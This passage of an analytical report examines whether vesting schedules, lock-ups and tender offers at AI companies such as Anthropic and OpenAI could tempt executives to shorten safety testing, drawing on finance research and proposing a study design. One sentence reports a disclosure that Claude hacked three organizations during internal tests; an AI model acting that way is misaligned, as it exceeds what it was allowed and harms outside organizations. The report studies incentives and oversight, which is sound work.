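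Staggered releases create several smaller temptations rather than a large one on a single day, much like the even vesting that Edmans and colleagues recommended. The protection is also temporary. If the damage from a decision took two years to come out, everyone who held vested shares at the listing could have sold them all by then. The company could still make them keep only the equity that hadn't yet vested.

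Investors know the release dates in advance. In MarketWatch, the fund manager Michael Kramer argues that the extra supply could push the share price down over the next year, though he acknowledges that holders may never sell many of the shares. If the price falls, holders who sell later would receive less. That gives them a reason to want good results when they can sell, though good results might not fully offset the fall.

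It is also unclear which results would impress investors most. At its price on November 24, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, and it had just reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. Investors who pay that much are probably betting on growth. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which concerned some of them, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An executive hoping to sell at a high price might therefore care more about revenue than about saving a few million dollars.

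### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 at $135 a share and a valuation of $1.77 trillion. No existing shareholders sold in its offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Musk and xAI's staff therefore couldn't sell at a fixed price before trading began, as Anthropic's founders could. Their first sales after the listing would be at the market price, which gives them more reason to care about results in the months that follow.

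Before Anthropic published its prospectus, it was considering lock-ups longer than the usual 180 days, the same article reports. Under the final schedule, staff could sell some shares immediately but must wait about a year to sell the rest.

OpenAI has also taken a step towards listing. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft registration document to the SEC, but it hadn't decided on the timing and said "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A company that files confidentially must publish its documents at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, so outsiders should be able to see OpenAI's lock-up terms before its shares start trading.

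Until OpenAI lists, tender offers will remain the main way for its employees to sell shares. The $9 billion they have already received may make them less likely to sell at the first opportunity after a listing, because an employee who has sold enough to buy a house and diversify their savings has less need to. Anthropic's employees had fewer opportunities to sell, and many passed up the one in early 2026, so they may have more reason to sell now.

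### Who controls spending at Anthropic

Release dates can affect a company's budget only by influencing people who have some control over it. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Both are founders with large holdings. They answer to a board that Anthropic designed to be less dependent on shareholders than most boards are.

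Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to begin the listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

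A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company. The Trust's Class T shares pay nothing and have no vote on most other matters.

The founders jointly own a single Class F share, which pays nothing but has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specific matters.

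| Group | Power over the company | Financial interest in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 50.1% of general votes, and the two top management jobs | About 240 million shares each |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | Trustees are supposed to have none |
| Employees | Vote on limited matters through Class E shares | About $232 billion of equity at the time of the listing |
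| Strategic partners holding Class N shares | Generally no vote | Same economic rights as ordinary shares |

The trustees have no shares to sell, so vesting dates and lock-ups give them no reason to favor short-term results. But their influence is indirect, because they choose directors rather than approve budgets, and those directors may own stock. Non-founder directors were among those allowed to sell shares on the first day, and Liddell's purchase gives at least one of them a personal stake in the share price.

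Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, the two groups inside the company with the most equity, to overrule the Trust if they act together. They may not use that power to raise the share price, since many of them presumably joined Anthropic because they share its stated purpose. But the arrangement offers less protection against their financial interests than the Trust's board majority might suggest.

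Anthropic's founders have less need than most founders to keep their shares in order to keep control, because the votes attached to the Class F share don't depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The founders can therefore sell or donate much of their stock and still control most shareholder decisions. According to Mowshowitz, control passes to the Trust once enough founders have left.

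Such strong voting control may also reduce some pressures towards myopia. The takeover threat Stein mentioned hardly applies, because nobody can buy enough Anthropic shares on the market to outvote its founders. Investors also can't easily remove the founders over a bad quarter. The directors elected by the Trust form a majority of the board, so they might be able to, but they have no obvious reason to do it over the share price.

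Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares, which gives them a further reason to stay. These shares carry votes but pay nothing, so the risk of losing them is unlikely to affect when employees sell their ordinary stock.

Some pressure for short-term results has nothing to do with anyone's equity. Google, which owns about 14% of Anthropic, can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo. The filing doesn't disclose the targets. If Anthropic were close to missing one, its executives would have a reason to raise revenue quickly even if none of them could sell a share for years. A rise in revenue or a cut in spending just before a lock-up release would therefore be weak evidence that the upcoming release caused it.

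## What the evidence predicts for safety spending at AI companies

No published study seems to have tested whether AI companies spend less on safety when their executives' equity vests, so any prediction is an inference from research on other industries. Safety spending includes the money, staff, computing power and time before release that a company gives to testing, security, safeguards and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

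The closest work, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), concerns companies' incentives more generally. It models one company that provides a language model and several others that compete to build products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits of its investment. The companies in the paper maximize profit, so this shortfall could exist even if no executive sold shares.

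*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at leading AI companies probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. That is plausible, but such steady pressure would lower safety spending all year. If share sales also affect spending, it should fall further before particular dates.

### Whether a cut would raise the price

Saving money on safety would barely change a large AI company's results. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A $20 million saving from postponing safety tests would have equaled about 0.1% of that revenue.

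Saving time could be worth much more. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, releasing it two weeks sooner would add about $130 million to the quarter. Moving computing power from safety research to paying customers could also add revenue if customers want more than the company can supply. Executives who want to impress investors should therefore be more tempted to shorten testing or reassign computing power than to trim the safety budget.

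A little evidence suggests that investors in AI companies respond to a single quarter's results. Mowshowitz reports that, before Anthropic's shares were listed, prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% on news that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. He thinks the fall would have been larger if traders hadn't already known that the company had been through a difficult period.

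Other forces move the share price far more than a slightly better quarter would. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Anyone selling shares would still benefit from the better quarter, but would have trouble detecting the benefit.

Some investors might welcome visible cuts to safety spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose could lead some investors to value the stock less. If so, evidence that the company was giving less weight to safety might raise the stock price. Stein's model doesn't cover this case, because managers in the model gain only from cuts that investors can't observe.

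If a private company bases its tender offers on an earlier valuation, the temptation to rush a release should be strongest before investors agree on that valuation, when a new product could still affect what they will pay. These investors can also ask for internal figures before they invest, so they may be harder to mislead than public shareholders.

At the other extreme, executives at Alphabet and Meta have less to gain from cutting safety work. Saving a few million dollars on testing AI models would barely change their companies' profits, and even an earlier release might hardly affect a share price that depends mainly on advertising.

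### Who decides and when they can sell

Anthropic's founders have the most influence over its budget, and the lock-up prevents them from selling shares again until about May 2027. Research managers can sell sooner. They may decide whether a test needs another week or which project gets scarce computing power, but they don't set the company's budget.

Staff who judge whether a model is dangerous may also own stock. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gives them a conflict of interest. One reader replied that AI companies might not have enough cash to pay them any other way. That explanation no longer fits Anthropic, which had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

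The conflict exists whenever staff own equity, regardless of when it vests. A researcher who plans to hold the stock for ten years could still lose a lot of money if the company abandoned a profitable model because it was unsafe. Vesting and lock-up dates can only make the conflict stronger at certain times.

At OpenAI, a limit on share sales can discourage the people who decide on testing from cutting it. If a tender offer lets each person sell up to a fifth of their vested shares, they keep at least four shares for every one they sell, so a lasting fall in the price would hurt them.

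### Cliffs and refresh grants

A simple way to measure how far a vesting schedule restrains an executive is to divide the equity still unvested after a quarterly instalment by that instalment. An executive with a ratio of 4 and no other shares would accept a lasting fall in the share price in exchange for a temporary rise at least four times as large.

The table applies this measure to two pay packages. The first is a single grant of $4 million that vests over four years, with a one-year cliff and quarterly instalments afterward. The second is a new $1 million grant every year, each vesting in sixteen equal quarterly instalments with no cliff. After a few years, four of these grants overlap, and each vests $62,500 per quarter. The share price stays constant in both.

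| Quarter | Vesting | Still unvested | Ratio | Lasting fall accepted for a temporary 1% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grant, end of the cliff | $1 million | $3 million | 3 | 0.33% |
| Single grant, next quarter | $250,000 | $2.75 million | 11 | 0.09% |
| Single grant, last quarter | $250,000 | Nothing | 0 | No limit |
| Yearly grants, first quarter after a new grant | $250,000 | $2.25 million | 9 | 0.11% |
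| Yearly grants, last quarter before the next grant | $250,000 | $1.5 million | 6 | 0.17% |

With a single grant, the temptation is high at the cliff, drops sharply in the next quarter, and then grows until nothing is left to vest. The ratio stays between 6 and 9 with yearly grants. It averaged about 7 in the quarterly records that Edmans and colleagues studied, so an established executive at an AI company with yearly refresh grants would have incentives much like those of the average chief executive in their sample.

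Most employees who stay will have both kinds of grant. If the $1 million grants start on the first anniversary of the original $4 million grant, then in the original grant's last quarter a total of $437,500 vests and $1.5 million remains unvested. The ratio of unvested equity to equity vesting that quarter is 3.4, compared with 0 for the original grant alone.

Refresh grants also help when damage takes a long time to appear. Suppose an executive makes a cut in the first quarter after a new grant, and the cut raises the share price for two years before the damage comes out. If the company then stopped making grants, the executive could sell $1.875 million of stock at the inflated price and would have only $625,000 left when the price fell. They would accept a lasting fall up to three times as large as the temporary rise.

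If the yearly grants continue, the executive receives two more before the damage becomes known. A grant worth $1 million buys fewer shares when the price is inflated, and those shares lose value when it falls. When the damage becomes known, the executive would still have $1.625 million of this newer stock unvested. With the loss on that stock included, the most damage they would accept for a temporary 1% rise in the share price is again about 0.11%, as if the damage had become known the next day. This holds only if the board sets grants in dollars and the executive expects to stay, since one who plans to leave within two years has much less to lose.

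Vesting cliffs matter mainly for new hires, who rarely set budgets, though a newly hired head of research would. OpenAI has abolished its cliff, but Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought this was unlikely to change start-up pay in general.

A vesting cliff may affect whether new employees speak up more than it affects how the company spends money. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, warning that AI could end humanity. His equity would have started vesting at six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. Coxon's case shows that a cliff doesn't silence everyone, but not how many people stayed quiet until their equity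 vested.

At Anthropic, these schedules currently matter less than the lock-up. A founder who sells the maximum in May 2027 will keep about 2.4 shares for every one sold, a lower ratio than an executive with yearly refresh grants would ever have.

### What outsiders can see

If an executive moves ten engineers from safety research to product research, the company's reported research total doesn't change. Outsiders are therefore even less likely to see a cut to safety spending than the research cuts that appear in quarterly records.

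People outside an AI company can see some of the results of its safety spending, because companies publish safety papers and reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which counts published papers by company, notes that some kinds of work are much easier to publish than others. Publishing research on how models work internally creates few problems. Some research on defending models against attack is safer to keep private, because attackers could use it to defeat the defenses. A company could cut this private work for months before anyone outside noticed.

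General warnings don't solve this problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors can learn from this that the danger exists, but not whether the company tested its latest model for six weeks or four. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. An investor who accepts the filing's account has no reason to look for a cut in safety spending.

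OpenAI publishes less about its finances than a listed company must, so the public would have even more trouble spotting a cut to its safety spending. The investors who set the tender price may see more, but they might not object, since a faster release could make their own investment more valuable.

### When and where cuts would appear

If the findings from other industries apply to AI companies, these companies are likely to shorten or delay safety work more often than they cancel it. Shortening a test by a few days does the company little harm, and unvested equity limits how much an executive would cut. Estimates from the quarterly records put the fall in investment at 3% to 11% of its normal level in a quarter with heavy vesting. The same percentage cut would shorten a ten-week testing period by two to eight days.

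The studies of injuries and pollution suggest that executives may cut more when other people bear much of the harm, so cuts to safety spending could be larger than cuts to other long-term investment. Even delaying safety work may do more damage than delaying an ordinary research project for the same time. If a company postpones a test until after it releases a model, the public uses an untested model in the meantime.

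The dates that matter depend on the company:

| Company | When the pressure should be strongest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October to December 2026 | Staff can sell many more shares just after the company reports these results |
| Anthropic | January to March 2027 | Founders can probably sell soon after these results |
| OpenAI, while private | The months before investors agree on a valuation | The valuation may set the price in the next tender offer |
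| Alphabet and Meta | Quarters when much of an executive's equity vests | Executives can usually sell soon afterward |

Companies are probably less likely to cut safety work if customers would quickly notice its absence. If a model leaks customers' data or insults their users, the company could lose revenue before anyone has sold shares. Research on catastrophic risks offers customers less immediate benefit. Cuts are therefore likely to affect unpublished research, repeated testing and maintenance of security systems more than published tests or features that customers use.

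If cuts to safety spending were spread evenly over the year, something other than equity vesting would explain them better. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and says its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Both give it a reason to hurry, whether or not anyone can sell shares.

### What could prevent a cut

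The people with the most influence still own a great deal of stock. Suppose Anthropic's founders could raise the share price by 0.1% before May 2027 by shortening a safety test. A founder who sold 69 million shares at $83 each would receive about $5.7 million more. If the shorter test later led to an incident that lowered the price by 10%, that founder would lose about $1.4 billion on the roughly 170 million shares they had kept.

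On these figures, shortening the test would pay only if it raised the chance of an incident by less than about 0.4 percentage points. That seems a strong deterrent, but nobody can measure such a small change in risk beforehand. The founders would have to rely on their judgment, and people tend to underestimate risks they profit from ignoring. The deterrent also stops growing once the damage would bankrupt the company, because shares can't fall below zero, so a disaster that kills a million people would cost a founder no more in stock than any other bankruptcy.

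It is also unclear how much investors would punish an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations during internal tests (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests*, 2026). The company was still private, so it had no daily share price to show how investors reacted, but they valued it far more highly in November than in February. The incidents may have kept the price lower than it would otherwise have been, but they clearly didn't make the company unattractive.

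Customers offer some protection against cuts to safety spending, since a bank, for example, may pay more for an AI system it can trust with its accounts. In Tsoy's model, though, the provider doesn't collect the full value of its safety work, so these payments only partly correct the problem. They do the least to prevent harm to people who never use the product.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also helps directors defend spending that lowers profit. But balancing several interests leaves them a lot of discretion, and a decision to shorten one test by three days would rarely reach them. A law requiring a specific test before release would restrain managers more directly, provided someone checked that the company had run it properly.

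### Staff equity and research

Equity can encourage long-term work as well as discourage it. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that stock options for ordinary employees led to more innovation. According to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, they compared the value of options per employee with the number of patents a company produced and how often later patents cited them. They also tested other explanations, such as financial constraints and being near similar companies.

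The effect was stronger where employees mattered more for innovation, where companies gave options to most of their staff, and where the options took longer to expire. The options worked mainly by encouraging employees to take risks.

This is good news for alignment research, where many projects fail and the successful ones may take years. A company that wants such work done should prefer employees who aren't afraid of failure. The same willingness to take risks would be less desirable in the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

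RSUs may instead encourage caution. *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Bova, Kolev and colleagues, 2015) found that companies took less risk when ordinary employees held more stock. Employees who own shares lose money when the price falls, so they have a reason to be careful. An AI company that replaces options with RSUs might therefore become more cautious about releases and less adventurous in its research.

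*Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a review of the research, concludes that the effects of stock options depend heavily on the company. Options can help young, innovative companies invest, but may do harm at companies that are large or have plenty of cash. Anthropic is young and innovative but also large, with plenty of cash, so it is hard to say which findings apply.

### How listing changes research

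Going public could affect safety research more than any single vesting date. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) found that after companies went public, their patents received about 40% fewer citations, while the number of patents didn't change. Bernstein concluded that the companies had moved towards more conventional projects.

Companies often go public after a breakthrough, so their later research could look worse even if going public had no effect. Bernstein therefore compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew. Many withdrew because the Nasdaq index happened to fall in the two months after they filed. He used the index's movements in those two months to predict which companies would go public, since a brief fall shouldn't otherwise affect a company's research over the next five years. Index movements at other times weren't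 linked to later innovation, which supports the method.

*Innovator's Dilemma* (Bernstein, 2017) summarizes, for a think tank, a study of nearly 2,000 technology companies. It reports that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after their company went public, and that those who stayed produced patents with 48% fewer citations. The companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies, and acquisitions supplied about 30% of their patents over five years.

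Inventors may leave because listing makes them rich. When Google listed in 2004, it warned investors that many senior employees might not have enough financial reason to stay because their first option grants had fully vested. *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2020) applied Bernstein's method to census data on US workers and found that listing raised the rate at which employees left for important jobs at start-ups by more than five percentage points, with the strongest effect in high-tech industries.

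Managers may also choose safer projects because they are easier to explain to investors. Bernstein tested this by looking at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board, which usually protects the chief executive more from shareholders. Patent quality fell much less at these companies, according to a Stanford article by Andrews (2013). Anthropic has a separate chair, but its founders' voting control should let them defend long-term research better than most managers of newly listed companies can.

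These results suggest that safety research at an AI company could suffer in two ways that its budget wouldn't show. The company could spend as much as before but choose easier projects with more predictable results. Experienced safety researchers could also leave once they can sell their shares, and the company might need months to replace them.

Both are only possibilities. The companies in Bernstein's study filed to list between 1985 and 2003, and few could have resembled a company worth a trillion dollars. Babina and colleagues describe the wider evidence on listing and innovation as mixed. Bernstein (2012) points out in *IPOs and Innovation* that departures needn't harm society, because inventors may do valuable work elsewhere. A safety researcher who left Anthropic to start an independent testing organization might reduce the risks from several companies at once.

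### Embedded evaluators as informed outsiders

In the quarterly records, vesting had almost no effect on investment at companies with several large shareholders. If AI companies have few shareholders who understand safety work, outside evaluators might take their place.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organizations. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to use embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to accept other limits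 on the pace of AI development only if the whole industry does.

Evaluators could be better than large shareholders at spotting a cut. They understand the tests and may learn within days that a company has shortened one. They also have no reason to welcome a higher share price if they own no stock in the company and don't depend on it for money.

Evaluators have less power than large shareholders to respond to a cut in safety spending. A large shareholder can vote against directors or sell enough stock to lower the price, while an evaluator can only complain or publish. The effect of doing so depends on whether directors, customers, regulators or investors care. If investors think the company spends too much on safety, news of a cut could even raise the share price.

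If an evaluator publishes in March that a company rushed its tests in December, employees may already have sold their shares in February, before the report could affect the share price. Requests to delay publication make this problem worse. A company could reduce it by agreeing never to delay a report past a lock-up release, an earnings announcement or a tender offer.

Evaluators might also miss the cuts that executives would find easiest to make. They can check whether a finished model received the usual tests, but unless they can see budgets as well as models, they may not know that a company moved half of a three-year alignment project's computing power to product development. To replace informed shareholders, they would need regular figures on staff and computing power and permission to report large changes promptly.

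### A test of vesting and safety spending

The most direct test would adapt the quarterly study in two ways. It would replace vesting equity with the value of stock that decision-makers can actually sell, and it would compare safety with other research at the same company:

change in safety spending − change in other research spending = *a* + *b* × sellable equity + controls + company and quarter effects + error

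Both changes would be percentages. Sellable equity would be the value of stock that the people who approve safety work can sell soon after the quarter's results, or in a tender offer whose price the quarter could affect. If they cut safety work before selling, *b* should be negative. Subtracting the change in other research removes the effect of a general shortage of money or computing power, but the test would also miss a cut that reduced all research by the same percentage.

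The test needs data that companies mostly keep private:

| Data needed | Where it exists | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly staff, computing power and money for safety | Internal budgets | No |
| Planned and actual testing time for each model | Project schedules and perhaps evaluators' notes | Only in part |
| When each decision-maker can sell, and how much | Vesting records, lock-up agreements and tender terms | Only in part |
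| Actual sales | Company records, and public reports by directors and officers of listed companies | Only for senior people |

None of the major AI companies appears to publish a separate quarterly figure for safety spending. A company that did would have to explain what it counted. Researchers would also need that definition to stay the same from quarter to quarter, because the company could otherwise raise the figure by relabeling existing work, such as fixing bugs or blocking spam.

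Counts of published papers are a poor substitute for data on safety spending. A paper may appear a year after the work began, so it is almost impossible to match with one quarter's share sales. Companies also publish less of some kinds of safety research, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The counts can also be wrong. An early version of that study left out some relevant papers because of errors in its code.

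The small number of companies is an even bigger problem. Edmans and colleagues had 26,724 quarterly observations, while five AI companies over three years would provide only 60. If the data were equally variable, the standard error would be about 21 times larger, making a cut of the size they found impossible to detect.

Researchers could get more observations by studying individual projects. A company might plan hundreds of safety tests a year, run by managers who joined at different times and can sell different amounts of stock. Researchers could then check whether tests ran shorter than planned when the responsible manager was about to sell. They should use plans made before the manager knew about the sale, and control for seniority, since managers who joined early own more stock and may also run the most urgent projects.

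Anthropic's lock-up releases would provide better dates than tender offers, because the company published the terms before the shares began trading. These dates are still imperfect, since many employees can start selling on the same day and a major model release might happen to fall just before it.

The timing of a drop in safety spending could help show whether short-term thinking by managers or the loss of staff caused it. If managers cut safety work to raise the share price, spending should fall before they can sell their shares and partly recover afterward. If experienced researchers leave once they can sell, spending should fall after that date instead. A study should also assess the quality of the safety work, perhaps by asking outside experts to judge old test reports without knowing their dates.

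A finding of no difference would be informative only if the study could have detected a cut of a few days. Shorter tests would not necessarily be worse, because companies may learn to test faster. Evaluators could check whether quality had fallen by repeating a sample of the shortened tests at full length and counting the dangerous behaviors the companies had missed.
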